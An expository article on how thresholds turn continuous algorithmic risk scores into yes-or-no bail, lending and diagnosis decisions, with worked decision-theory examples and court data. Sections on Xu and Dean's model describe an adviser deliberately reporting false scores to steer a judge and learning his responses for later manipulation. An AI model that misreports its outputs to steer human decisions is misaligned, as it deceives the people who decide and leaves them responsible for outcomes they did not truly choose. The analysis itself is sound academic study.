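# Continuous recommendations and binary decisions: how a threshold over a score links them

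## Scores, recommendations, thresholds and decisions

An algorithm that assesses defendants, borrowers or patients usually produces a number on a scale with many steps, but the person who receives the number often has only two options: release or detain, approve or reject, treat or wait. A threshold usually links the number to the decision. The person chooses one option if the number, or his own view after seeing it, reaches a certain value, and the other if it falls short. The subject belongs partly to decision theory, the study of what someone with given aims should choose under uncertainty, and partly to game theory, because the adviser and the person who decides may want different things.

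Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, asked how much an algorithm can influence a human decision through its recommendations alone. They let the recommendation and the decision take any value between 0 and 1, and said their setting still applies to binary decisions made by comparing an underlying score with a threshold. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, made the same modelling choice, which they said was for convenience, and expected their main results to carry over to threshold rules. Neither paper proves that its analysis extends to binary decisions, which raises the question of how far an adviser can influence a yes-or-no decision.

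### From features to decision

A judge must decide, soon after an arrest, whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Suppose he should release anyone whose probability of complying with bail, which here means returning to court when required, is at least 0.75. An adviser reads the file first and sends him an assessment.

New York City has a system much like this. Under the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026), every defendant starts with 25 points and can lose points for eight factors, including six for a bench warrant in the past year, five for having no address and three for a pending case. For each band of scores, the guide gives the number of released people, out of 100, who came to every court date: 72 for scores of 16 to 18, 83 for 19 or 20, and 96 for 25. A threshold of 0.75 therefore falls between 18 and 19 points.

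The notation below follows Xu and Dean's, with a threshold added. All values lie between 0 and 1, and higher values are better for the defendant. A recommendation can also be a simple yes or no. "Judge" means whoever makes the final decision, including a loan officer.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| m | ideal decision | the value the adviser thinks right for the case; here, the true probability of compliance |
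| n | recommendation | what the adviser reports to the judge; it may differ from m |
| x′ | observed features | the facts about the case that the judge sees and uses |
| g | response function | the rule that turns n and x′ into the judge's own assessment: y = g(n, x′) |
| y | underlying judgement | that assessment; where the decision is continuous, y is the decision |
| t | threshold | the value of y at or above which the judge says yes |
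| n* | cut point | the recommendation at which a given judge switches from no to yes |

For example, a defendant has a true probability of compliance of m = 0.78, and an honest adviser reports n = 0.78. One judge thinks the tool is too optimistic and subtracts 0.05 from whatever it reports. His underlying judgement is y = 0.73, which is below his threshold of t = 0.75, so he detains the defendant. His cut point for the reported score is n* = 0.80. A second judge has the same threshold but takes the score at face value, so her cut point is 0.75 and she releases the defendant. The only difference between the judges is how they interpret the score.

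The response function must also depend on x′, as the decisions of New York judges show. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, studied 251,917 arraignments, the hearings at which judges make this decision, from 2021 to 2023. Where the assessment favoured release, judges followed it only about half as often for people with no current address as for people with a settled one, even though the assessment had already deducted points for the missing address. Goh, Rempel and Weill interpret this as judges giving the factor too much weight, so that the same n led to a lower y.

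Xu and Dean assume that the judge knows nothing the adviser does not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) drop that assumption in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts. Their judge may notice things that are not in any database, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. Fatigue or a defendant's manner may also sway him while giving him little information. The useful part of what he observes is private information, and it complicates nearly everything that one can prove about the simpler chain.

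### Four ways to pair advice with a decision

Either end of the chain can be fine or coarse, and courts supply an example of each pairing.

Malaysia has tried pairing a continuous recommendation with a continuous decision. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice*, the magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu first used a sentencing tool in February 2020, in drug cases, and officials stressed that it was meant to guide judges, not replace them. SoyaCincau (2020), a Malaysian technology site, reported two sentences that the same magistrate imposed on the same day. She imposed twelve months in one case, where the tool had recommended ten, and followed its recommendation of nine in the other. Here y is on the public record in months, so readers can calculate the difference between the recommendation and the sentence.

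The running example is a New York judge who looks only at the 25-point score and then either releases or detains the defendant. He receives a finely graded recommendation and makes a binary decision. His y is in his mind, and the record shows only which side of t it fell on. Lending is similar up to a point. In one of Xu and Dean's examples, a loan manager receives a credit score and accepts or rejects the application, but if he accepts, he also sets an interest rate, which makes his decision continuous.

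The closest example of a "detain" label given to a judge choosing between release and detention is a randomised trial in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions use. It takes nine inputs (age and eight facts about criminal history) and produces two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence. A local framework then converts these into advice on release, bail and monitoring. For their analysis, the researchers reduced the advice to two values, release without cash bail or not, and compared it with judges' decisions, which were made on paper files without a hearing. The judges were much harsher than the tool. In 52.7% of the cases where they did not see the assessment, they imposed cash bail although the tool favoured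 release; in the cases where they saw it, the share was 46.1%. The trial is an imperfect example of a pure label because the printout also gave judges the scores and the inputs behind them.

In the same courtrooms, Utah judges also receive a binary recommendation for a decision with more than two options. Imai and colleagues sort the decisions into four categories: release, low cash bail, high cash bail, and remand, which means jail with no chance to pay. In the two bail categories, the judge also sets an amount. A recommendation against release is consistent with bail of a few hundred dollars or many thousands, so it doesn't help the judge choose the amount.

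### Prediction, recommendation, decision

A prediction is a claim about what will happen, such as that 78 of 100 defendants like this one will come back to court. A recommendation, in the everyday sense, names something to do, and a decision is the act of doing it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) reproduce the European Union's legal definition of an AI system, which lists predictions, recommendations and decisions as separate kinds of output. People who discuss "the algorithm" often don't distinguish between them.

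In 2011, Kentucky unintentionally separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how the state's officers scored each defendant's risk from 0 to 24 and sorted the totals into low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) and high (14 to 24). An officer then telephoned a judge and could tell him the level, but not the points. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for every low or moderate case, while the scoring stayed the same. Judges then set money bail less often in the cases the recommendation covered, and Albright attributes most of the change to the recommendation itself. If the recommendation had only restated the prediction, a judge who already knew the level would have had no reason to change his decisions.

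Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a value judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 35% risk of reoffending should count as high, and whether the threshold should be lower for violent crimes. Data alone can't answer these questions, because the answers depend on how bad it is to jail someone who would not have reoffended, compared with releasing someone who would. Gillis and colleagues add that even a fully automatic system contains a rule of this sort, whether or not anyone has written it down.

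Imai and colleagues emphasize a second gap between scores and recommendations, which is that even a perfectly accurate prediction can support a bad recommendation. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if the court does nothing, but not what he will do if the court sets bail. Some defendants would behave the same either way, and for them a bad score is a poor reason to intervene.

Xu and Dean use "recommendation" for anything the adviser sends, including a bare probability or a credit score, while Albright uses it only for advice that names an action. The symbol n denotes a recommendation in the wider sense. A "yes-or-no recommendation" is a recommendation in both senses.

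### The judge's threshold and the printed cut-off

The threshold t is how much assurance the judge wants before he releases someone, though he may never have put a figure on it. Whoever wrote the rule chose the printed cut-off, which is on the adviser's scale rather than the judge's.

New York has several printed cut-offs, which depend on the charge. The Criminal Justice Agency recommends release from 12 points for a misdemeanour, from 16 for a nonviolent felony and from 19 for a violent felony. These cut-offs correspond to return rates of 62, 72 and 83 in 100 in the agency's own figures. Goh and colleagues explain the pattern as a built-in assumption that judges will want more assurance when the charge is worse. The cut-offs do not track the risk of absence, since people released on violent felony charges are more likely than others to return. A defendant with 17 points gets a recommendation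 of release if his charge is a misdemeanour, and "consider all options" if it is a violent felony. A judge who releases only when the probability of return is at least 0.75, and who takes the printed rate of 72 in 100 at face value, would detain him on either charge.

The threshold printed in a guideline can be far from the one that matches what judges already do. Kentucky's printed threshold lay between 13 and 14 points, which put 90% of cases on the lenient side. Before the law, judges had set lenient bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a threshold matching their existing practice would have recommended lenient bail only below 4 points. Judges could override the printed threshold by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk".

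New York's judges often depart from the threshold printed on the assessment, so it can't be taken as a judge's own threshold. Where the assessment recommended release on a violent felony charge, Goh and colleagues found, judges released the defendant without conditions in 30% of cases and set bail or ordered detention in 41%. Most of the others got supervised release. All these defendants were in bands where at least 83 in 100 people return, so a judge with a threshold of 0.75 who believed the figures would have released them all. Perhaps the judges wanted more assurance than that, did not believe the figures, or knew something about the case that the score left out. They may not have looked at the assessment at all, a possibility that Goh and colleagues say their data cannot exclude. Decisions also varied by borough, although the printed key was the same across the city. On nonviolent felonies,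 judges followed a recommendation of release 72% of the time in the Bronx and about 40% of the time in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

### Control without command

Albright places decision systems on a spectrum, from a person deciding without an algorithm to a rule built on the algorithm dictating the outcome. In between are systems that give the person predictions, either alone or with recommendations. Xu and Dean's concept of "control" applies to these intermediate systems. The adviser cannot overrule the judge and can influence the decision only through its choice of recommendation, n. It has full control if, for every case, some available recommendation leads the judge to the adviser's ideal decision, so that g(n, x′) = m.

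An adviser who has learned that the judge habitually subtracts 0.05 reports 0.83 for a defendant whose true figure is 0.78. The judge subtracts, arrives at 0.78 and releases the defendant. He was free to decide otherwise, but he did what the adviser wanted because of a number the adviser knew was wrong. This can be seen as correcting a bias. Xu and Dean also see a danger that the designer of such a tool could get the decision it wants while the judge is held responsible for the result.

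Information can be lost at three points between the case file and the record. Before the judge sees the case, someone may reduce the score to a word, as Kentucky's officers did when they reported both 6 and 13 points as "moderate". When the judge decides, the record shows the same entry, "release", for a defendant at 0.76 and another at 0.99. Afterwards, nobody learns whether the defendants he detained would have returned to court.

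## Why yes-or-no decisions rest on a threshold

The figure of 0.75 in the bail example comes from how bad the judge thinks each of two mistakes would be. He can detain someone who would have come back to court, or release someone who then stays away. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model algorithmic advice using this pair of mistakes. They write c_I for how bad a needless detention is and c_II for how bad a harmful release is, and they count a correct decision as zero. Their "bad" outcome is a new crime or a missed court date, whereas the running example counts only missed dates.

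### From two costs to one threshold

Let p be the risk of a bad outcome as the judge sees it, so that p = 1 − y. If he releases the defendant, his expected cost is p × c_II, the chance that things go wrong times the cost if they do. If he detains the defendant, it is (1 − p) × c_I. Release is the better choice as long as p × c_II is no larger than (1 − p) × c_I, which rearranges to

p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II).

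Suppose the judge thinks a harmful release is three times as bad as a needless detention, so that c_I = 1 and c_II = 3. He tolerates a risk of 1/4, so his threshold for the probability of compliance is t = 0.75. For a defendant at 0.78, the expected loss is 0.66 from release and 0.78 from detention, so he releases. For a defendant at 0.73, it is 0.81 from release and 0.73 from detention, so he detains. Because both cases are close to the threshold, the wrong decision would add only 0.12 to the expected loss in the first and 0.08 in the second. For a defendant at 0.99, the expected losses are 0.03 and 0.99, so wrongly choosing detention would add 0.96.

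The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the formula can also be used to calculate that ratio from a given threshold. A judge who mechanically applied New York's three printed cut-offs (return rates of 62%, 72% and 83%) would treat a harmful release as roughly 1.6, 2.6 and 4.9 times as bad as a needless detention. The cut-offs imply these ratios even if the agency never considered them.

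The assumption that correct decisions carry no loss is easy to drop. Detention takes up a cell and deprives a person of liberty even if he would have absconded. If every detention carries an extra loss of 0.2, the tolerated risk rises to 1.2/4 = 0.30 and the threshold falls to 0.70. There is still only one threshold, because each option's expected loss is a straight line in p, and two different straight lines cross at most once. McLaughlin and Spiess focus on judges who fear blame for overruling an algorithm, so that the recommendation itself shifts the threshold.

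### When a cut-off on the score is the best rule

A judge usually has to infer a probability from points on a form, or from a file and the person in front of him. His threshold on the probability becomes a cut-off on the points only if more points always mean a higher probability.

Suppose a judge releases defendants whose probability of returning to court is at least 0.75, which means odds of 3 to 1. If 90 of every 100 defendants return, the odds are 9 to 1 before the judge looks at a defendant's score. To account for the score, the judge multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how common the score is among people who return divided by how common it is among people who don't. If the ratio is one half, the odds drop to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 0.82, and the judge releases the defendant. If it is one quarter, they drop to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69, and the judge detains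 him. The judge should release a defendant whenever the ratio is at least one third, because that keeps the odds at 3 to 1 or better.

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that a cut-off on this ratio can be justified without knowing costs or starting odds. A court might, for example, accept releasing at most one in ten of the defendants who would abscond. Among all rules within that limit, a cut-off on the likelihood ratio releases the most defendants who would return.

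The proof in *Weak-Star Compactness and the Neyman–Pearson Lemma* (Hanel, 2025) compares the cut-off rule with any rival rule that also releases one absconder in ten. Where the two rules disagree, the cut-off rule releases people with ratios above the cut-off, and the rival releases people with ratios below it. These two groups contain equal numbers of absconders, so the group with the higher ratios must contain more people who would return. On a coarse scale such as New York's 25 points, the court might have to toss a coin for people exactly at the cut-off to release exactly one absconder in ten.

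Defendants' reliability varies by degrees, though, so one rule might do well with fairly reliable people and another with very unreliable ones. Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, showed that for any rule a judge might use, some cut-off rule does at least as well at every degree of reliability, provided the likelihood ratio between any two degrees never falls as the score rises. Scores that follow a normal, binomial or Poisson distribution meet this condition.

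Hanel's version of the theorem assumes only one thing about the losses, which is that release is the worse option below some point on the reliability scale and the better option above it. The losses can be of any size. The theorem shows that the judge should use a cut-off, but not where to set it. Hanel also proves that, if every score is possible at every degree of reliability, none of the cut-off rules can be dropped, because a stricter one does better with unreliable defendants and worse with reliable ones. To choose among them, the judge needs either the sizes of the losses or a quota.

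The condition on the evidence can fail. Exercise solutions from UCLA's mathematics department give an example with the Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails. A statistician must decide from one observation whether it came from a narrow or a wide version of the curve, both centred on zero. The likelihood ratio in favour of the wide curve falls as the observation rises towards zero, then rises again, so large negative and large positive values both favour the wide curve. No single cut-off on the observation can put both extremes on the same side. The ratio does keep rising with the observation's distance from zero, so a cut-off on that distance works. Body temperature is a more familiar case, since 34 degrees and 40 degrees are both reasons to call a doctor.

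Any yes-or-no rule can be described as a threshold on some number, because one could give every yes a 1 and every no a 0. The claim that yes-or-no decisions rest on a threshold is therefore informative only if the judge actually has the number in mind or the adviser can report it.

### Why there are only two options

A judge may have only two options for several reasons. Sometimes the act is indivisible, because a defendant spends the night either at home or in a cell. Sometimes the law provides a short list of categories, and the judge has to pick one. A judge with a few minutes for each case could also, in principle, devise conditions for each defendant, but somebody would have to draft, explain and enforce them, and the improvement over a standard option may not justify the work.

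Even a freely adjustable decision can end up at one of its extremes. Suppose the judge could choose the share of the waiting period, a, that the defendant spends at liberty, and suppose costs build up evenly over time. His expected cost is then

a × p × c_II + (1 − a) × (1 − p) × c_I.

For the defendant at 0.78, the total cost is 0.66a + 0.78(1 − a). Every extra day of liberty lowers it, so the judge should choose a = 1. For the defendant at 0.73, the total cost is 0.81a + 0.73(1 − a), so the judge should choose a = 0. A compromise gives a weighted average of the costs at the two extremes, which can never be less than the lower of the two. Costs that are linear in the action therefore produce a threshold even when the judge is free to choose an intermediate action.

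Gillis and colleagues use a curved loss in their model, in which the penalty is the square of the gap between the decision and the outcome. If a return counts as 1 and an absence as 0, the penalty for a decision a is (1 − a)² when the defendant returns and a² when he doesn't. For the defendant at 0.78, the expected penalty is 0.22 at a = 1 but only about 0.17 at a = 0.78, where it is lowest, because the best choice under squared error is always the expected value. The defendant at 0.73 would get 0.73, almost the same treatment as the one at 0.78, whereas under a linear loss he would be jailed and the other released.

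The right loss function depends on how harm grows with the size of the error. Squared error suits estimates, and perhaps prices or doses, where one large error is much worse than several small ones. Bail may be closer to the opposite case, where each additional day in jail adds less harm than the one before. If the first few days do most of the harm, because the defendant loses his job, then a short detention is a worse compromise than the linear formula implies, and the judge has even more reason to choose an extreme.

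### Thresholds set by capacity

So far the threshold has come from the judge's view of the costs, but it can also depend on the number of places available. The decision about one person then depends on who else is being considered. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants score below 0.75 but the jail has only 20 free beds. The judge has to release the ten lowest-risk defendants among the 30. If those ten score above 0.70 and the other 20 score below it, his effective threshold is 0.70, the same as if every detention carried an extra cost of 0.2. With enough free beds the next day, he would detain a defendant scoring 0.72 whom he would have released the day before.

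*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies services that must ration places, such as follow-up appointments for hospital patients or advice for struggling students. An algorithm flags people who score above a cut-off and encourages them to ask for the service. Some flagged people never ask, and some unflagged people ask anyway. If there are more requests than places, the service allocates the places at random.

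In their worked example, 100 people have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. A flagged person asks for a place in the service with probability 0.6, and anyone else does with probability 0.1. Someone who weighs only false alarms against missed cases flags the top 40%, which produces about 30 requests. If the service has 40 places, this leaves ten unused, and the best policy is to flag the top 60%. If it has only ten places, requests from people with lower scores crowd out those from people with higher scores, and the best policy is to flag just the top 30%.

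In this example, empty places are a much bigger problem than crowding. With 40 places, the wider cut-off raises the combined score of the people served from 21 to 26. With ten places, the narrower cut-off raises their average score only from 0.70 to 0.71. In a more realistic simulation, based on data from a sepsis warning system in eight New York hospitals, Chan, Han and colleagues found that commonly used thresholds achieved up to 40% less than the best one.

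A capacity threshold also changes how an adviser can influence decisions. If a judge has a fixed threshold of 0.75, an adviser who adds 0.05 to every score gets more people released. But if the judge fills a fixed number of places from the top of the list, adding 0.05 to every score has no effect because the order stays the same, so the adviser can help one person only by moving him above someone else.

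### More options and more risks

Real bail decisions usually involve more options than release and detention. Supervised release is a common third. Suppose the costs remain 1 and 3, and supervision costs 0.2 per defendant and halves the risk that he will miss court. If p is his probability of missing court without supervision, release has an expected cost of 3p, supervision 0.2 + 1.5p, and detention 1 − p. Release has the lowest expected cost for anyone whose probability of compliance is above about 0.87, detention for anyone below 0.68, and supervision for everyone in between. The defendants at 0.78 and 0.73, whom the single threshold separated, both get supervision. If supervision cost 0.4 instead, it would never have the lowest expected cost, and the single threshold of 0.75 would apply again.

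Thresholds also work for choices among more than two options, with more cut-offs, provided the options have a natural order. Karlin and Rubin's theorem covers any finite number of actions. Under somewhat different conditions, Brown, Cohen and Strawderman showed in *A Complete Class Theorem for Strict Monotone Likelihood Ratio With Applications* how to replace any rule that sometimes responds to a higher score with a lower action.

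Treating a decision with three options as if it had two can give a misleading threshold. A researcher who recorded only "released without conditions" and "everything else" would place this judge's threshold at 0.87 and infer that he thought a harmful release was 6.5 times as bad as a needless detention, when the true ratio is 3. This may explain some of the apparent strictness of New York's judges, who often ordered supervised release.

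Cash bail is harder to fit into this account. The amount is nearly continuous, but the result is often binary, because defendants go home if they can pay and stay in jail if they can't. The highest amount a defendant can pay depends on their means, which the judge may not know. Two judges may therefore set the same amount and have one defendant go home and the other stay in jail, so the amount is a poor guide to either judge's y.

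Risk can also be the wrong way to rank people for supervision, because check-ins are wasted on people who would have returned anyway, and perhaps on people determined to flee. A court deciding only who gets supervision might want the people in the middle of the risk scale, and no single cut-off on risk can select them. A better score would measure how much supervision changes a person's behaviour. Much of the earlier research that Chan, Han and colleagues review takes this approach, ranking people by the predicted effect of a service and setting the cut-off according to the budget.

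Judges who use the Public Safety Assessment face a different problem because they have two risks to weigh. Suppose a missed court date counts as 3 units of harm, a new crime as 9 and a needless detention as 1. One defendant has a 20% risk of missing court and no risk of a new crime. The expected harm is 0.6 if he is released and 0.8 if he is detained, so the judge should release him. Another has a 20% risk of a new crime and no risk of missing court. His expected harm is 1.8 if released and 0.8 if detained, so the judge should detain him. Both have the same 80% chance of causing no trouble, so a score that measures only that chance can't distinguish them.

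A single score can still work if it weights the two risks as the judge does. But an adviser who uses different weights will rank some pairs of defendants in the opposite order from the judge, so no threshold on that adviser's score will reproduce the judge's decisions. A judge may also set a separate threshold for each risk, so that an excellent record of coming to court does not make up for too high a risk of a new crime.

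### Judges who differ in skill

Two judges with similar cases may decide differently even if they have the same threshold, because one may read files better than the other. Suppose a judge learns nothing from the files and knows only that 80% of defendants return. His y is 0.80 for everyone, so with a threshold of 0.75 he releases everyone. He looks more lenient than a colleague who detains a fifth of her defendants, but her threshold may also be 0.75.

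Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separated the two explanations in a study of radiologists who examine chest X-rays for pneumonia in the American veterans' health system. Patients there reach a radiologist more or less at random, so radiologists at the same hospital see similar mixes of cases, but their diagnosis rates still differ. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%.

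If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases, because a lower threshold flags more patients, both sick and healthy. But Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed more also tended to miss more. Differences in threshold alone cannot produce that pattern, but differences in skill can. In their estimated model, variation in skill explains 39% of the variation in diagnoses.

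In the model, a radiologist's best cut-off also depends on skill. The estimates suggest that radiologists regard a missed pneumonia as worse than a false alarm, so one who can't reliably tell which patients have pneumonia does best to diagnose on weaker signs. This is consistent with the cost formula, which fixes the probability of pneumonia at which a radiologist should diagnose it. The strength of the signs needed to reach that probability depends on how well the radiologist reads the image.

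Currie and Macleod (2018) draw a similar distinction among physicians choosing between more and less intensive procedures. Doctors whose decisions respond more to information about the patient's condition get better results, and doctors also differ in how they use the same information. Changing prices, which would move a doctor's threshold, therefore won't reliably produce good decisions. Similarly, in Chan, Gentzkow and Yu's model, policies that improve radiologists' skill do better than a uniform guideline for when to diagnose.

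## Steering a continuous decision with a recommendation

An adviser's recommendation, n, helps shape the judge's underlying judgement, y, before any threshold is applied to it. In the simplest cases, y is itself the decision, as when a lender sets an interest rate. How precisely the adviser can steer the judge depends on the judge's response function, g.

### The model and its assumptions

In Xu and Dean's model, the adviser has a long list of facts about each case, and the judge uses only some of them, x′. A lender might consider an applicant's income, while the adviser also has ten years of payment records. This gives the lender a reason to consult the adviser even if the two want different things. The adviser wants the decision y to be as close as possible to its ideal decision, m.

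Xu and Dean assume that the adviser knows m without error and knows which facts the judge uses, and that the judge has no private information. They also begin with a judge whose g never changes. These assumptions are generous, and Xu and Dean call their results a "fundamental limit", meaning what an adviser could do in the best case.

Relaxing each assumption causes a different problem. If the adviser is wrong about m, even perfect steering produces the wrong decision. If it doesn't know which facts the judge uses, it can't tell which version of g applies to the case. And if the judge has noticed something the adviser hasn't, the same recommendation will produce different decisions in cases that look identical to the adviser.

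### When control is possible

Xu and Dean prove that, in any given case, some recommendation n leads the judge to decision m if and only if m is in the range of g, the set of all decisions he would make as n varies from 0 to 1.

The adviser can produce m by sending some n exactly when m is in the range, because the range is by definition the set of values that some n produces. Full control therefore requires m to be in the range in every case. Since this result follows directly from a definition, what matters in practice is how wide the range is for a real judge.

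Xu and Dean give the example of a judge who knows only which of three groups a defendant belongs to. For the first group, the judge's decision moves from 0 to 1 as the recommendation moves from 0 to 1, so the adviser can obtain any decision in that range.

For the second group, the judge's range is limited but includes every decision the adviser might want, so the adviser still has full control. Suppose the decision is a sentence, where lower values mean harsher sentences, and the judge never goes above 0.3 for murder. If the adviser's ideal for murder defendants is always between 0.05 and 0.25, and the judge's range covers those values, the limit never rules out a decision the adviser wants.

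For the third group, the adviser can't always steer the judge to its target. If the target for a defendant is 0.8 but the judge never goes above 0.6 for that group, the best the adviser can do is send a recommendation that gets the judge to 0.6.

A biased judge can therefore be easy to control. The judge who subtracts 0.05 from every score has a range from 0 to 0.95, so an adviser who knows this can get almost any decision. A judge who never looks at the recommendation, however fair-minded he is, has a range of one value per case, so the adviser can get only the decision the judge would have made anyway.

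### A judge who misreads probabilities

Xu and Dean's main example is a judge who distorts probabilities in a way that psychologists have often observed. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The model, which Richard Gonzalez and George Wu proposed in 1999, is easiest to write with odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p):

odds(y) = δ × odds(n)^γ.

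This equation is called the linear-in-log-odds model because taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with slope γ. The slope measures how well the judge distinguishes between probabilities in the middle of the scale. He distinguishes them fully at γ = 1, but near γ = 0 he treats almost everything between "certainly not" and "certainly" as "maybe", which Xu and Dean compare to a child's understanding of probability. Changing δ raises or lowers all his judgements together, and δ can depend on x′, so he can be more lenient towards some people than others.

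A loan manager with δ = 1 and γ = 0.5 takes the square root of the reported odds. Suppose an applicant has a 0.8 chance of repaying, or odds of 4. If the adviser reports 0.8, the manager arrives at odds of 2, a probability of 0.67, and charges too much or turns down a good loan. To bring him to odds of 4, the adviser has to report odds of 16, a probability of 0.94.

The same method works for every target. In this model a report of 0 always produces a decision of 0, and a report of 1 produces a decision of 1. Between them, y rises continuously with n, so it passes through every value exactly once. The adviser therefore has full control, and exactly one report achieves each target:

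odds(n) = (odds(m)/δ)^(1/γ).

The required exaggeration soon pushes reports very close to 1. For the manager to believe in a 0.95 chance of repayment, the adviser must report 0.997, and for 0.99 it must report 0.9999. Many tools round to whole percentages. If the highest report short of certainty is 99%, it raises the manager's belief only to 0.91, and the adviser can't produce any belief between 0.91 and 1. In this model, the adviser has full control only if it can report very fine differences near the ends of the scale and the judge becomes completely certain when the adviser claims to be.

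Xu and Dean's second example is a judge who sees only whether a defendant is a man or a woman and is more lenient to women. The adviser's ideal decision is 0.4 for one defendant of each sex. To get it, the adviser must report 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man. These figures fit the formula with γ = 0.5 and a δ of about 1.1 for women and 0.5 for men. With those values, honest reports of 0.4 would lead to decisions of about 0.47 for the woman and 0.29 for the man. So the adviser has to give two equally reliable people very different scores for the judge to treat them alike, and anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the adviser was biased against women.

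Xu and Dean note that the judge may be lenient because he knows how men and women differ on average, rather than because he is prejudiced. Research from 1990 found that women were more likely to appear in court. Relying on this difference would still be a mistake if the recommendation already accounted for it, because he would be counting it twice.

Exaggeration can also do harm if the adviser is wrong about g. Suppose the adviser believes the loan manager's γ is 0.5 and reports 0.94 to get a decision of 0.8. If the manager's γ is really 0.8, he arrives at 0.90, whereas an honest report of 0.8 would have brought him to 0.75, which is closer to the target. Steering also makes the adviser's errors about the applicant matter more. If the true chance of repayment is 0.6 and the adviser thinks it is 0.8, successful steering produces a decision of 0.8. An honest report of 0.8 would have led a manager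 whose γ is 0.5 to 0.67, because his distortion happens to offset part of the adviser's error.

### Learning how the judge responds

So far we have assumed that the adviser knows g. Xu and Dean also study identification, meaning whether the adviser can work out g from a record of past cases. In the linear-in-log-odds model, it can if the record includes two cases that look the same to the judge but came with different recommendations, and if the visible features vary enough across the record to separate each feature's effect from the others'.

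Suppose a lender sees two applicants with the same visible features. For the first, the adviser reported n = 0.5, or odds of 1. Since 1 raised to any power is 1, γ has no effect and the odds of the lender's judgement equal δ. If the record shows y = 0.6, then δ = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. For the second, the adviser reported n = 0.8, or odds of 4, and the record shows y = 0.75, or odds of 3. Then 3 = 1.5 × 4^γ, so 4^γ = 2 and γ = 0.5. The adviser now knows how the lender responds to any report about applicants of this type. To get a decision of 0.8 for the next one, it should report 0.88.

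Any two distinct points determine the model, because it is a straight line in log-odds. Using 0.5 and 0.8 just keeps the arithmetic simple.

The adviser can obtain these points without lying. Applicants who look the same to the lender may differ in ways that only the adviser can see, so honest reports about them will differ too. In Xu and Dean's example, a lending officer sees only an applicant's gender and receives a credit score, so two women with different honest scores are enough. The designer of a tool could therefore run it truthfully for years and still collect the data needed to steer its users later. Adding random noise to the recommendations would also create variation, but Xu and Dean note that this may be unrealistic or undesirable because it could make individual decisions worse.

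The result needs the recorded values of y, so it doesn't carry over directly to a file of approvals and rejections. It also assumes that the lender follows the formula exactly. Real lenders are inconsistent, so an adviser would need many pairs of cases to average out the variation. Two points can't test the formula either, since a line passes through any two points. The adviser would need at least a third recommendation to discover that the lender's response isn't linear.

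Private information is a more serious problem, because more data of the same kind won't solve it. Suppose the second applicant also made a better impression in person, and that without this impression the lender would have arrived at 0.70 instead of 0.75. The lender's true γ is then about 0.32. The adviser attributes the whole increase to its own report, so it overestimates the lender's responsiveness and exaggerates too little next time. This error is especially likely with honest reports, because people with better records may well make better impressions. Random noise would avoid the error, because it is unrelated to the impression an applicant makes.

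### A judge who averages

The loan manager in the earlier example has no opinion of his own about the applicant until the report arrives. A simpler rule, and one that psychologists have tested far more often, gives the judge a prior opinion h and has him move part of the way from it towards the recommendation:

y = (1 − w)h + wn.

The weight w is the share of the distance that he moves. With h = 0.4 and w = 0.4, the rule becomes y = 0.24 + 0.4n. If the adviser's ideal decision is 0.6 and it says so, the judge moves only to 0.48. To get 0.6, the adviser must report 0.9. In general, it must report

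n = h + (m − h)/w,

so at this weight it has to place its report two and a half times as far from the judge's opinion as the decision it wants.

The scale ends at 1, however, and a report of 1 moves this judge only to 0.64. A report of 0 moves him to 0.24. The adviser cannot produce a decision outside that interval, including the 0.78 that would be right for the defendant in the bail example. The interval's width always equals w, so a weight of 0.4 on advice always excludes 60% of the scale, but the interval's position depends on h. If the judge's prior opinion of the defendant had been 0.7, the interval would have run from 0.42 to 0.82, and a report of 0.9 would have produced 0.78.

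This is the limited range that Xu and Dean describe. An adviser can have full control over an averaging judge only if the judge's prior opinions are never far from the adviser's ideal. In the linear-in-log-odds model, by contrast, an extreme enough report can overcome any disagreement. This difference comes from how each judge responds to a report of certainty. Research on advice-taking bears on which judge is closer to real people.

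### How people respond to advice

In the standard experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate (the advice) and may then revise his own. The weight of advice, w in the formula above, is the distance he moves divided by the distance between his first estimate and the advice. Because he gives his first estimate before seeing the advice, the experimenter also observes h.

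In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events and paid them for accuracy. The average weight on the advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students gave it less than half the weight on average. At the average weight, a student who guessed that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and then saw an estimate of 1830 would have moved to about 1885. Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's.

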